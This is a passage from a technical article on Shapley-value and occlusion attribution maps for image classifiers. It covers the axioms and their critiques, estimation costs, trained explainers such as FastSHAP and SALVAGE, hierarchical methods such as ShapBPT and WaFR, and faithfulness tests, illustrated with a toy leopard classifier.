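| Dummy | A patch that never changes the output scores 0. | The cloth scores 0 for the leopard logit. |
| Additivity | If an output is the sum or difference of two others, so are its scores. | The leopard map minus the tiger map is the map of the logit difference. |

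The proof also shows where the scores come from. Any value function is a sum of terms, each of which adds a fixed amount when all the patches in a certain group are visible and nothing otherwise. Patches outside the group score 0 for that term, by the dummy axiom. Patches inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require them to share the amount equally. Additivity then combines the shares from all the terms. The leopard logit is

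3 × flank + 3 × leg − 3 × flank × leg + 2 × face

so the flank gets 3 − 3/2 = 1.5 and the face gets 2.

The same rule applies to the "study room" score of Deng and colleagues, which is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book. The book gets 3 + 2/3 = 3.67, and the desk and the lamp get 0.67 each. Unlike the occlusion scores, these add up to the full output of 5. The Banzhaf value, a related measure that gives every set of other patches the same weight, assigns 3.5 to the book and 0.5 each to the desk and the lamp. These add up to only 4.5, so the Banzhaf value violates efficiency.

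Additivity is the most disputed axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, we could give 0 to every patch that never changes the output and split the total equally among the others, so that the flank, leg and face each get 5/3 ≈ 1.67 for the leopard logit. This satisfies the other three axioms but ignores how much each patch adds. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed to explain models that add up their inputs, but doubt that it suits models that multiply them.

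### Shapley values of three outputs

The averaging works with any output. These are the exact Shapley values for three outputs of the toy classifier:

| Patch | Leopard logit | Leopard–tiger logit difference | Log-probability of leopard (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotted flank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| spotted leg | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| cat face | 2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| striped cloth | 0 | −1 | −0.31 |
| total | 5 | 2 | 1.39 |

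The first two columns illustrate additivity. The Shapley values for the tiger logit are 0, 0, 2 and 1, and subtracting them from the leopard column gives the values for the logit difference. The values in bits sum to log₂(0.876 / 0.333) = 1.39, where 0.876 and 0.333 are the probabilities of "leopard" for the full image and for an empty one.

The face has the highest score for the leopard logit and zero for the logit difference, just as it did with occlusion, so its importance depends on the output. The spots get a nonzero score only with averaging, since occlusion gave them zero for all three outputs. The output and the averaging are therefore separate choices that can be combined freely.

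### Occlusion as the last term

When the set S in the Shapley formula contains every patch except i, its term compares the full image with the image without patch i, so it is the occlusion score. Its weight is (n − 1)! × 0! / n! = 1/n, or about half a percent for 196 patches. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) calls this part of the average the "full-context" Shapley value.

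The other set sizes also have a total weight of 1/n each. We can therefore average a patch's effect separately for each number of other visible patches, and then average the results. In bits, this gives:

| Patch | No others visible | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others (occlusion) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flank or leg | 1.448 | 1.003 | 0.585 | 0 | 0.76 |
| cat face | 0.491 | 0.136 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.18 |
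| striped cloth | −0.653 | −0.356 | −0.111 | −0.112 | −0.31 |

The occlusion column contains the PMI scores from before. The "no others visible" column shows the effect of adding a single patch to an empty image. A spotted patch has a strong effect there, and the effect shrinks as the other spotted patch becomes more likely to be visible already.

Sarpong and Commey correctly describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single set of patches. Contrary to their claim, this estimate can be biased even when the patch is statistically independent of the rest of the image. Suppose spots appear independently on the flank and the leg, each in half of all images, and removing a patch means averaging over what it could contain. The spots' expected contribution to the leopard logit is then 2.25 when both patches are hidden and 3 once either is visible. The flank's Shapley value is (0.75 + 0)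 / 2 = 0.375, but its occlusion score is still 0.

Their running example also contradicts the statement. Its output is x₁ × x₂, both inputs equal 1, and zeros replace removed inputs. Each input has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing either one lowers the output by 1.

Taking the surrounding patches into account when removing a patch makes a difference only if the patches aren't independent. Occlusion matches the Shapley value when a patch has the same effect whichever other patches are visible, which depends on the classifier. The face meets that condition for the leopard logit, where both methods give 2. It doesn't when the effect is measured in bits, because the softmax makes each patch's effect depend on all the logits. A patch's effect when the patches are added in one randomly chosen order is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, but occlusion generally isn't, because it always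 adds the patch last.

### Images that are mostly hidden

Because every set size has the same weight, about half of a Shapley value comes from images with more than half of their patches hidden, and only about a tenth comes from images that are at least 90% visible. Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such unusual inputs, so its outputs for them may be irrelevant to the prediction we want to explain. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP uses, so that its explanations made the models look fair.

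The usual reply is to fill the hidden patches with plausible content or to fine-tune the classifier on masked images. Kumar and colleagues consider this a catch-22, because a patch can then get credit for helping to predict the hidden ones, even if the classifier ignores it. Suppose that only the flank can supply the 3 points for spots. With both spotted patches hidden, half of the fillings have spots on the flank, and with the leg visible, nine out of ten do. The spots' expected contribution to the logit is 1.5 with neither patch visible, 2.7 with the leg alone and 3 whenever the flank is visible. Averaging the two orders gives

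flank: (1.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.9

leg: (1.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.6

The leg gets two thirds as much credit as the flank, even though the classifier never uses the leg. If hiding a patch only removed that patch's points, the flank would score 3 and the leg 0.

Kumar and colleagues cite opposing views on this kind of indirect credit. Adler and colleagues want an explanation to show when one feature stands in for another, as a postcode can for race. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical for an unused feature to get credit. The leg's 0.6 misleads an engineer who wants to know which pixels to check.

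Kumar and colleagues also object that exact conditional values require a separate distribution for every set of features. Covert and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformer reduces this problem, but the leg still receives indirect credit. Unfamiliar images and indirect credit affect occlusion less, because it hides only one patch at a time.

### Shared credit for redundant patches

The spots add 3 to the leopard logit and the face adds 2, but the face gets the highest Shapley value because two patches share the credit for the spots. If ten patches contained spots and any one of them were enough to add the full 3, each would score 0.3. On the map, the face would look almost seven times as important as any spotted patch.

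One reply is that the symmetry axiom requires equal shares, and that a reader can add up the scores of all the spotted patches. For the leopard logit the sum is indeed 3. But Kumar and colleagues prove that, in general, treating two redundant features as one changes the scores of the others as well. The toy classifier shows this for the log-probability if we merge the flank and leg into a single patch:

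| Patch | Four patches (bits) | Spots merged into one patch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| spots, total | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| cat face | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| striped cloth | −0.31 | −0.42 |

The face's score has risen by almost a third, although the picture and the classifier are the same. A finer grid that splits the spots into more patches would lower the score instead. A Shapley map therefore depends partly on the patch size, even with a perfect removal method.

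Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want equal shares. In their example, a beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle has both mutations, the philosopher Peter Lipton would name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation is necessary. If long wings count as 1, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Removing one cause at a time gives the temperature 1 and each mutation 0, which matches Lipton's preference. The zeros that seem like a fault of occlusion are correct if the question is which patches are necessary on their own.

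### Opposite interactions with the same score

In the altered toy classifier, the spots count only if the flank and the leg are both visible. Measured on the leopard logit, the score of either spotted patch in the two classifiers is:

| Measurement | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score | 0 | 3 |
| Effect when added to an empty image | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |
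| Interaction between the two patches | −3 | 3 |

The Shapley value is the same although the classifiers combine the patches in opposite ways. The interaction in the last row is

v(flank and leg) − v(flank) − v(leg) + v(empty image)

which is negative if the patches duplicate each other and positive if they need each other. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to pairs and larger groups. This restores the missing information, but an image has far too many pairs of patches to show on one heatmap. A simpler check is to report the occlusion score beside the Shapley value.

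Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example in which a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. The output's expected value is zero unless every input is known, so all the inputs get the same Shapley value regardless of their size. With two inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5.

### Relevance and usefulness

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero, or score an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes-or-no functions with such misleading rankings exist for any number of variables.

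An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if there are spots on the flank or the leg, and 0 otherwise. Each has spots in half of all images, independently of the other. In one image, the flank has spots and the leg is plain. The flank alone guarantees the output, so the leg is irrelevant. Before either is visible, the expected output is 0.75, and revealing the plain leg lowers it to 0.5. If the flank is already visible, revealing the leg changes nothing. The leg's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, (−0.25 + 0) / 2 = −0.125.

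That score would mislead someone looking for the smallest sufficient explanation, but it correctly reflects that a plain leg is evidence against spots. The objection therefore rules out using Shapley values to identify minimal sufficient sets, though it does not show that they fail as averages. The objection is harder to dismiss when an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, because readers generally take a higher score to mean greater importance.

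Kumar and colleagues doubt that the averages answer questions people ask. Shapley values explain why the output differs from the output for a reference input. For the toy classifier, the reference is an empty picture, which gets a leopard probability of one third. Few people would compare a picture of a leopard with an empty one. A logit difference lets the user name a rival class, but the reference picture stays the same.

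A high score also doesn't show how to change the output. In one of the paper's examples, the output is 2 − (x − 1)² and x averages 0. An input of x = 1 has a Shapley value of 2, but raising x further lowers the output. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP, a popular package for Shapley explanations, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Weerts and colleagues, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Neither study concerns patch maps, but a heatmap shows even less about how its scores were computed.

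### Choosing patches as a group

The patches with the highest Shapley values need not form the most informative group. In the toy picture, the flank and the leg have the highest Shapley values in bits, and showing only these two gives a leopard probability of 0.909. Showing only the flank and the face gives a higher probability, 0.946, because the leg is spotted like the flank and adds nothing once the flank is shown.

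MoXI, the method of Sumiyasu and colleagues, accounts for such overlaps. It starts with an empty image and repeatedly reveals the patch that raises the class's score most, given the patches already visible. Sumiyasu and colleagues show that this is also the patch with the highest sum of its effect on an empty image and its interaction with the patches chosen so far. In the toy picture, MoXI reveals a spotted patch, then the face. A second version starts with the full image and repeatedly removes the patch whose absence lowers the score most.

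To test whether MoXI avoids choosing duplicates, the team built pictures of four handwritten digits and trained a network to add up the digits, counting repeated ones once. With two or three digits visible, the network was more accurate when the digits were chosen by MoXI than when they were chosen by Shapley values.

The main test used ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly. When the model saw only 4% of the patches (about 8 of 196), its accuracy was 90% with the patches MoXI chose and 25% with those that had the highest Shapley values. Accuracy was 4% with attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, and 2% with Grad-CAM. For a picture of a duck, MoXI's first patches included some of the sea, while the other methods chose only the duck.

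MoXI's lead is unsurprising, because it searches for patches that produce a high score on their own, which is what the test measures. The result does show that the top-ranked patches in a Shapley map can summarize a prediction poorly. However, a few patches that are enough for a correct prediction may not be the ones that matter most in the full image.

Choosing one patch at a time can also fail. When MoXI's second version selects two patches to remove from the toy picture, it removes the face first, because removing either spotted patch alone has no effect. Whichever patch it removes next, the leopard probability stays at 0.844 or higher. Removing the two spotted patches instead would lower it to 0.259.

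In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about greedy rankings in general: the best set of k regions may not be the first k of any such ranking. They propose two remedies, CoPAIR and TRACE. CoPAIR merges small regions into larger groups, tests each group alone and then every pair of the best groups. TRACE draws random sets of exactly k regions, keeps the sets with the highest scores and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. It returns the best set it has found, which may not be the best possible.

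### From patches to nested regions

Since the scores depend on how the image is divided, several recent methods replace square patches with regions that follow the image's content. Most of them use the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The groups appear in random order, as do the members within each group, and each group appears in full before the next begins. If the flank and the leg form a group in the toy picture, the group gets the merged patch's 1.57 bits and each member gets 0.78. The face and the cloth still score 0.24 and −0.42, as after the merger.

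The grouping can also give equivalent patches different values, so it is important to have a good reason for it. Suppose a spotted tail could supply the same 3 points as the flank or the leg. The Shapley value gives each patch 1. If the flank and the leg form a group and the tail is on its own, the Owen value gives the flank and the leg 0.75 each and the tail 1.5.

SHAP's own method for images repeatedly cuts the picture in half along its longer side, which forms a tree of nested rectangles. To score a region, it follows the tree down to that region. At every split, the other half is either completely visible or completely hidden, and the method averages the two cases. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShapBPT* that these cuts ignore the contents of the image, so isolating an object can take many of them. If a segmentation program supplies fixed outlines instead, the explanation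 method can't refine any that are wrong.

ShapBPT starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, preferring pairs with similar colours, a small area and a short outline. It then works down the tree of merges, splitting the region with the highest total score until it runs out of forward passes. Rashid and colleagues report that it finds objects with fewer forward passes than splitting the image into rectangles does. In their 20-person study, participants preferred its maps. The method assumes that areas of similar colour have similar Shapley values, which is plausible for a leopard's face but less so for its spotted coat.

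Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the symmetry and dummy axioms don't suit images. They consider symmetry inapplicable because two pixels in a convolutional network hardly ever have the same effect when added to every set of other pixels. But an axiom does no harm if its condition is rarely met. Against the dummy axiom, they argue that neighbouring pixels can absorb a pixel's influence, so every pixel in a region scores about zero even though the region is necessary.

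The spotted patches are a counterexample to this. The dummy axiom gives a patch zero only if adding it to any set of other patches has no effect. The flank has no effect while the leg is visible, but it does when the leg is hidden, and its Shapley value is 1.5. Zhou and colleagues describe a weakness of occlusion, not of the Shapley value.

Their practical proposal, O-Shap, doesn't depend on this argument. It uses edge detection to find large regions and builds smaller ones inside them, forming a tree. It then applies the symmetry and dummy axioms to groups within this tree. Zhou and colleagues report that its attributions are more accurate than those of seven SHAP variants on five image datasets and one tabular dataset.

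*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) also changes the unit, but does so because a heatmap shows where the evidence is and not what kind of structure it is. It extracts connected light and dark shapes, which may be nested, and labels each with one of eight sizes and one of six forms, such as "circle" or "elongated". An explanation can then show that a large elongated shape supports the class and a small rectangle counts against it. Because the labels mean the same in every image, the method can also summarise which shapes support a class across a dataset.

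Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with both kinds of tree. The ImageNet results below are averages over three classifiers.

| Players | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| nested rectangles | 0.847 | 0.280 |
| colour regions (ShapBPT) | 0.792 | 0.175 |
| labelled shapes (MorphoSHAP) | 0.876 | 0.126 |

ShapBPT beats the rectangles on deletion but loses to them on insertion, so following the colours of an image is not always an advantage. MorphoSHAP is best on both tests here and on EuroSAT's satellite images. On the other three datasets, ShapBPT beats it on one of the two tests. The 43 participants in a user study chose MorphoSHAP's explanation as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials, compared with 24.6% for ShapBPT and 15.2% for Grad-CAM. The study measured how readable the explanations are, not whether they describe the classifier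 correctly.

MorphoSHAP replaces hidden shapes with grey but always leaves the background outside all the shapes visible, so evidence there gets no score. Nested shapes also share credit for evidence they both contain. If a small circle that supplies 3 points lies inside a larger shape, revealing either one shows the circle, so each gets 1.5. The heatmap adds up the scores of all the shapes that contain a pixel, so the circle's pixels get 3 and the rest of the larger shape gets 1.5 despite containing no evidence. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture.

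Square patches have a practical advantage for vision transformers because attention masking works only on whole patches. If a region's border cuts through a patch, part of that patch must be filled in, and the score again depends on the filling.

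## What each kind of explanation costs to compute

The computation needed for a patch map depends mainly on how many partly hidden images the classifier has to process. For 196 patches, this number can range from zero to more than any computer could handle.

### Counting passes for 196 patches

Occlusion needs one forward pass for the full image and one for each of the 196 patches, or 197 in total. Filling each removed patch with several sampled contents takes one pass per sample. PatchSampler usually uses eight samples per patch, which takes 1 + 196 × 8 = 1,569 passes. Overlapping windows add many more, which is partly why Prediction Difference Analysis took up to 70 minutes per image.

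Exact Shapley values require a pass for each of the 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) possible sets of visible patches. At a billion passes per second, one map would take about 3 × 10⁴² years.

MoXI's greedy ranking lies in between. It tests all 196 patches in the first round, the remaining 195 in the second, and so on, for a total of 196 × 197 / 2 = 19,306 passes. Danese and colleagues report the same number.

| Method | Passes for one image |
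|---|---|
| Patch logits | 1 |
| Occlusion | 197 |
| Occlusion with 8 samples per patch | 1,569 |
| MoXI, ranking every patch | 19,306 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 19,502 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 10⁵⁹ |

Switching between logits, odds and bits adds almost no computation, since each pass returns the logits of all classes. Anyone who saves the 197 lists of logits from an occlusion run can later compute the weight of evidence, PMI, information gain or logit difference against any rival class without running the classifier again. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the lists take up less than a megabyte.

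The removal method can greatly affect the amount of computation, because it determines how many passes each mask needs. A Shapley estimate with 1,000 masks takes 8,000 passes with eight fillings per mask, but only 1,000 with the fine-tuned transformer of Covert and colleagues, which has to be trained first.

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. On images 2,048 pixels wide, Danese and colleagues timed LIME at 171 seconds for 1,000 passes and KernelSHAP at 4.9 seconds for 1,002. These times cover the whole procedure, including setup and calculations outside the classifier.

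### Shapley values from random orders

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to sample some of the possible orders instead of going through them all:

1. Run the classifier on the empty image.
2. Put the patches in a random order and reveal them one at a time, with a forward pass after each.
3. Credit each patch with the change in the output when it appears.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each patch's credits.

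All orders start with the empty image and end with the full one, so the classifier has to process those two images only once. Each order then adds 195 passes. The credits within one order always add up to the full image's output minus the empty image's output, so even a poor estimate satisfies the efficiency axiom.

The estimate is right on average, but halving its error takes four times as many passes. In the toy picture, the flank adds either 3 or 0 to the leopard logit in any single order, so an estimate from one order is always off by 1.5 from the Shapley value of 1.5. The typical error falls to 0.15 with 100 orders and to 0.015 with 10,000.

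### KernelSHAP: regression on random masks

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together by fitting a regression. It looks for one score per patch such that, for any set S of visible patches,

v(S) ≈ v(empty image) + sum of the scores of the patches in S

It requires the scores of all the patches to add up to v(full image) − v(empty image). For the other masks it minimises the squared error, with the weight

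weight of S = (|S| − 1)! × (n − |S| − 1)!

These weights differ from those in the Shapley formula, but the best fit over all masks gives exactly the Shapley values. For four patches, masks with one or three visible patches have a weight of 2, and masks with two have a weight of 1. For the leopard logit, the Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 0 give a total weighted squared error of 27, the lowest possible for scores with that sum. Dividing the 5 points equally among the flank, the leg and the face gives an error of 28.

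The error can't reach zero here because no set of fixed scores can represent that spots count only once. The weights matter for the same reason. On the "study room" score, a regression that weights all masks equally and doesn't fix the sum returns the Banzhaf values instead of the Shapley values.

With 196 patches, KernelSHAP can use only a small sample of the possible masks. If we draw them in proportion to their weights, about one in six shows or hides just one patch, and fewer than one in 500 shows exactly half. Each KernelSHAP pass provides some information about every patch, whereas an occlusion pass tests only one. But the regression needs roughly 196 different masks to have a unique solution for the 196 scores, and far more for that solution to be stable.

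Covert and colleagues write that sampling methods can take hundreds or thousands of passes per prediction. They found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for their vision transformers. Users often reduce the number of regions instead. Danese and colleagues, for example, ran KernelSHAP on 50 regions of similar colour, which makes the regression easier but the map coarser.

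### Two runs, two maps

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, measured how much KernelSHAP maps change between runs on ten image datasets. They used CLIP classifiers with 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, made one map per image with 500 random masks, and then repeated the procedure on the same classifiers with new masks.

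Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between the lists of the ten highest-scoring patches in each pair of maps. It is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average IoU was 0.211, so the two lists typically shared only three or four patches. Two random lists would share about two, for an IoU of roughly 0.12.

With 1,000 masks in the second run, the overlap rose to only 0.233. The first map still used 500 masks, so its noise limited how well any second map could match it. The measure is also strict when many patches have nearly equal scores, because small errors then change which of them make the top ten. Even so, the brightest patches in a single 500-mask map largely reflect sampling noise. The noise would probably be worse with 196 patches, because four times as many scores would have to be estimated from the same 500 masks.

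A second run with different random masks shows how much the estimated Shapley values vary between runs. This check takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the true values. Occlusion with a fixed filling gives the same map every time, so it doesn't need the check.

### Training a network to predict Shapley values

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every image. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second network, the explainer, to produce the solution directly. The explainer looks at the full image and returns a score for every patch in one pass. Its training uses the same regression error as KernelSHAP, averaged over many images:

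loss = average of [v(S) − v(empty image) − sum of the predicted scores of the patches in S]²

Each training step draws some images and random masks, runs the classifier on the masked images and adjusts the explainer to reduce the loss. The masks are sampled according to KernelSHAP's weights. Training doesn't require computing Shapley values for the images beforehand, because the exact values minimise the loss.

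Covert and colleagues applied this to vision transformers with 196 patches and called the method ViT Shapley. They run the masked images through a fine-tuned copy of the classifier. The explainer, also a vision transformer, returns the scores for all classes at once. They found it important to start the explainer from an already trained network instead of from scratch. A final correction makes the scores add up to the right total.

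They also proved how the loss limits the error:

average distance from the exact Shapley values ≤ √[2H × (loss − smallest possible loss)]

The distance is the square root of the sum of the patch scores' squared errors, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is 5.85 for 196 patches. In the toy picture, the masks have a total weight of 22, so the loss is 27/22 for the exact Shapley values and 28/22 for the equal division among three patches. With H = 1.83, the formula gives a distance of 0.41, which matches the actual distance between the equal division and the Shapley values.

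Nobody knows the smallest possible loss for a real classifier. It is zero only if the classifier simply adds up the effects of its patches. When the loss stops falling, it may be close to the minimum, or the explainer may have stopped learning. The theorem shows that the training has the right goal, but not how accurate a particular map is. Covert and colleagues concede that the explainer isn't guaranteed to give exact values, and point out that no other approximation is either.

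### SALVAGE: two values per patch

Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, changed both the loss and the masks. They object that squared error treats probabilities as ordinary numbers, although probabilities can't be negative and have to add up to 1. Their explainer, SALVAGE, learns two values per patch for each class, one for when the patch is visible and one for when it is hidden. For any mask, it predicts

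class probabilities = softmax(sum of the "visible" values of the visible patches + sum of the "hidden" values of the hidden patches)

Training minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, between these probabilities and the classifier's output for the masked image. The patch's score is its "visible" value minus its "hidden" value. This idea comes from rearranging the Shapley formula so that a patch's value is the average output with the patch minus the average output without it. For the flank and the leopard logit, these averages are 4 and 2.5, and the difference is again 1.5.

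The second change deals with masks that teach the explainer very little. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the average probability of the class was 95% when patches appeared in random order. Most random masks therefore leave the prediction almost unchanged. SALVAGE uses the explainer's current scores to choose more useful ones:

1. Rescale the patch scores for the class to run from 0 to 1.
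2. For half of the masks, pick a random number of patches to keep and favour those with high scores.
3. For the other half, favour those with low scores, so that the important patches tend to be hidden.

This produces a better balance between images the classifier still recognises and images it doesn't. In the team's tests, the maps were better than those from random masks at each stage of training.

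However, these changes make it less clear that the scores are Shapley values. The mask weights determine what a regression estimates, as the "study room" example shows, and guided masks no longer follow KernelSHAP's weights. The softmax also brings back the problem that logits have no fixed zero. If a patch's "visible" value rises by the same amount for every class, the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the patch's score rises for every class. With more than two classes, nothing in the loss rules this out. The scores may still rank patches well, but this has to be tested because it doesn't follow from the Shapley axioms.

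### When does training pay off?

A trained explainer needs one pass per image, but its training takes a great many. Naouar and colleagues used 32 masks per image, batches of 64 images and about 18,000 steps, which gives

32 × 64 × 18,000 ≈ 37 million masked passes

How many images someone has to explain before the training pays off depends on the alternative:

| Alternative | Passes per image | Images needed to break even |
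|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 197 | about 187,000 |
| A regression with about 1,000 masks | 1,024 | about 36,000 |
| KernelSHAP run to convergence | 100,000 | about 370 |

This rough estimate leaves out gradient computation, which is smaller than it may seem because the explainer runs once per image, not once per mask. It also leaves out the 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning the classifier on masked images.

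The rows also aren't directly comparable, because occlusion is exact for what it measures, while a trained explainer has an unknown error. For a few hundred images, running an existing method usually takes less computation than training an explainer, unless the user wants fully converged Shapley values. A hospital that explains every scan from one classifier for years could easily save more computation than the training used. But it would have to train a new explainer whenever it replaced the classifier, and Naouar and colleagues warn that an explainer may not match its classifier, especially on images unlike the training data.

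### Classifiers that explain themselves

Using the explainer as the classifier is one way to avoid a mismatch between two networks. When every patch is visible, SALVAGE's formula reduces to the softmax of the summed "visible" values, which approximates the original prediction. Naouar and colleagues report that the explainer classifies ImageNette with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the original classifier, and a set of pet photographs with 93.6%, compared with 95.9%.

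The patch values then add up to the prediction by construction. However, they explain the new classifier, and they explain the original only where the two agree. The network also processes the whole image before it assigns a value to any patch, so a patch's value can depend on pixels outside that patch.

Another option is to train a classifier to output both the class and its own Shapley values in a single pass. This requires only small changes to the network, and users no longer have to maintain a separate explainer. But the Shapley values are still learned estimates, and they can be wrong even though they share most of the network with the classification task.

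Yoshikawa and colleagues tried to avoid repeating the training for each new dataset. They trained two copies of CLIP on ImageNet, one only to classify and the other also to reproduce KernelSHAP maps made with 500 masks each. They subtracted the first copy's weights from the second's and called the difference an explainability vector. They then added 0.7 times this vector to the weights of classifiers they had fine-tuned for ten other datasets.

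The modified classifiers returned patch scores in one pass, and their average accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.0% to 88.6%. Their top ten patches overlapped with those of the reference KernelSHAP maps by 0.279, a higher overlap than a new KernelSHAP run with 1,000 masks achieved. Yoshikawa and colleagues suggest that training a network on many noisy maps may average out the noise.

Part of the gain seems to depend little on the individual image. In a control experiment, the team repeated the training with the ImageNet maps shuffled, so that each image came with another image's map. The resulting vector still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch. A network can apparently come fairly close to the usual ranking by learning where important patches tend to be.

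The initial computation was also large. If the team made maps for all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, that alone took about 640 million passes.

### Searching from coarse to fine

With squares of a fixed size, occlusion needs more passes for larger images. An image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels contains more than a million squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and each would need its own pass. Many methods keep the number of passes constant by making the squares larger, which loses detail.

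Danese and colleagues combine a search with a regression and call the method Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR). For images larger than the classifier's usual input, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full image, then remove each of 16 large squares in turn. This takes 17 passes.
2. Select every square whose removal changes the logit by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level. Increases and decreases both count.
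3. Split each selected square into four and test the new squares one at a time.
4. Repeat until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or the budget runs out. The limit is 2,048 passes, including those for the next step.
5. Run 127 random masks over a 16-by-16 grid, and use a regression to rank the areas that the search did not resolve.

The nested squares form a quadtree, in which each split square has four children. Each split costs four passes, so if the search splits at most k squares at any level, its cost is

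passes for the search ≤ 17 + 4 × k × number of levels

An image 8,192 pixels wide has eight levels. With k = 4, the search takes at most 145 passes, or 272 with the random masks. Doubling the image's width adds one level and at most 4k passes, whereas it would quadruple the total number of passes for occlusion with squares of a fixed size. On artificial images with one target each, Danese and colleagues measured an average increase of 4.7 passes per doubling.

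The bound is useful only if k stays small. In a test with an artificial classifier that averages the evidence from its targets, images 8,192 pixels wide took 201 passes with one target and 772 with 16. Evidence spread over much of the picture would use up the budget of passes.

Haar wavelets, which describe an image by averages and by contrasts between neighbouring blocks, reduce the computation in two places. The first is the removal step, which fills each region with average colours. On 100 photographs of industrial defects, the search took an average of 98 passes with this fill, compared with 143 with plain grey. Grey also removes the colour, so more squares crossed the threshold and had to be split.

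The second place is the regression, which represents the patch scores as a sum of single patches and larger wavelet patterns and penalises solutions that use many terms. A few patterns can then describe a large object that would otherwise need dozens of separate scores. With wavelets, 51 masks gave as good an insertion score on the convolutional network ResNet-50 as 127 masks without them.

At 224 pixels, WaFR skips the search and fits the regression to 1,023 masks, using 1,024 passes in total. The masks hide about half the patches and don't follow KernelSHAP's weights, so the scores are not Shapley estimates.

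### Gigapixel slides

The largest test images were microscope slides of lymph nodes, 26,880 to 110,848 pixels wide. On these, WaFR needed a median of 176 passes, with a range of 166 to 902. Starting with large regions does not guarantee that a search will need few passes, however. HiPe, an earlier hierarchical search that splits regions by a different rule, took a median of 88,997 passes on the same 20 slides when it had no limit, and 2.4 million on one of them.

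A pass also works differently on a slide than on a photograph. The slide classifier cuts the image into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, turns each into a list of features, and combines the lists into one prediction. WaFR hides only whole patches, so it can store the features and rerun just the last step. On a larger set of 49 tumour slides, this took a median of about one second per slide, after a single feature extraction of about 37 seconds. In a separate test without stored features, a map took 8 to 32 minutes, with a median of 16. Both kinds of run use a similar number of passes, so reports on slides should give running times as well as pass counts.

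### Evidence that the search can miss

The search splits a region only if removing that region alone changes the output. Suppose the flank and the leg of the toy leopard lie in one large square and the face in another. Removing the first square lowers the leopard logit by 3, and removing the second lowers it by 2, so the search splits both. The flank and the leg are now in separate squares, and removing either one alone leaves the logit unchanged. The search therefore continues into the face but stops at the spots on the flank and the leg, although together they contribute more to the logit than the face does.

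Danese and colleagues tested this with an artificial classifier that needs only one copy of a target. The search found one copy whether there were two or four. With trained networks and two or four copies, WaFR and three other removal-based methods each found between 29% and 70% of the copies.

The random masks in the last step offer some protection because they often hide both copies at once. If two patches are each hidden independently half of the time, about a quarter of the masks hide both, and the regression can credit them. But the regression uses the coarse 16-by-16 grid, so in a very large image a small duplicate can show up only as part of a much larger block.

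## How faithfulness is tested

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real classifier, so researchers test maps indirectly. They change the image and check whether the classifier's output changes as expected from the map. They need separate tests for whether the map ranks the patches correctly, whether its scores have the right sizes, and whether the highest-scoring patches are enough for the prediction, because a map can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

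| Claim | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The order is right | deletion | how fast the class probability falls as patches disappear, highest scores first |
| The sizes are right | Faithfulness Correlation, sensitivity-n, muFidelity, infidelity | how well summed scores match the output changes for many sets of patches |
| The top patches suffice | insertion, sufficiency | how fast the class probability rises as patches appear, highest scores first |

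### Deletion and the redundant pair

*RISE* (2018), which presents an attribution method based on random masks, also sets out the usual deletion procedure:

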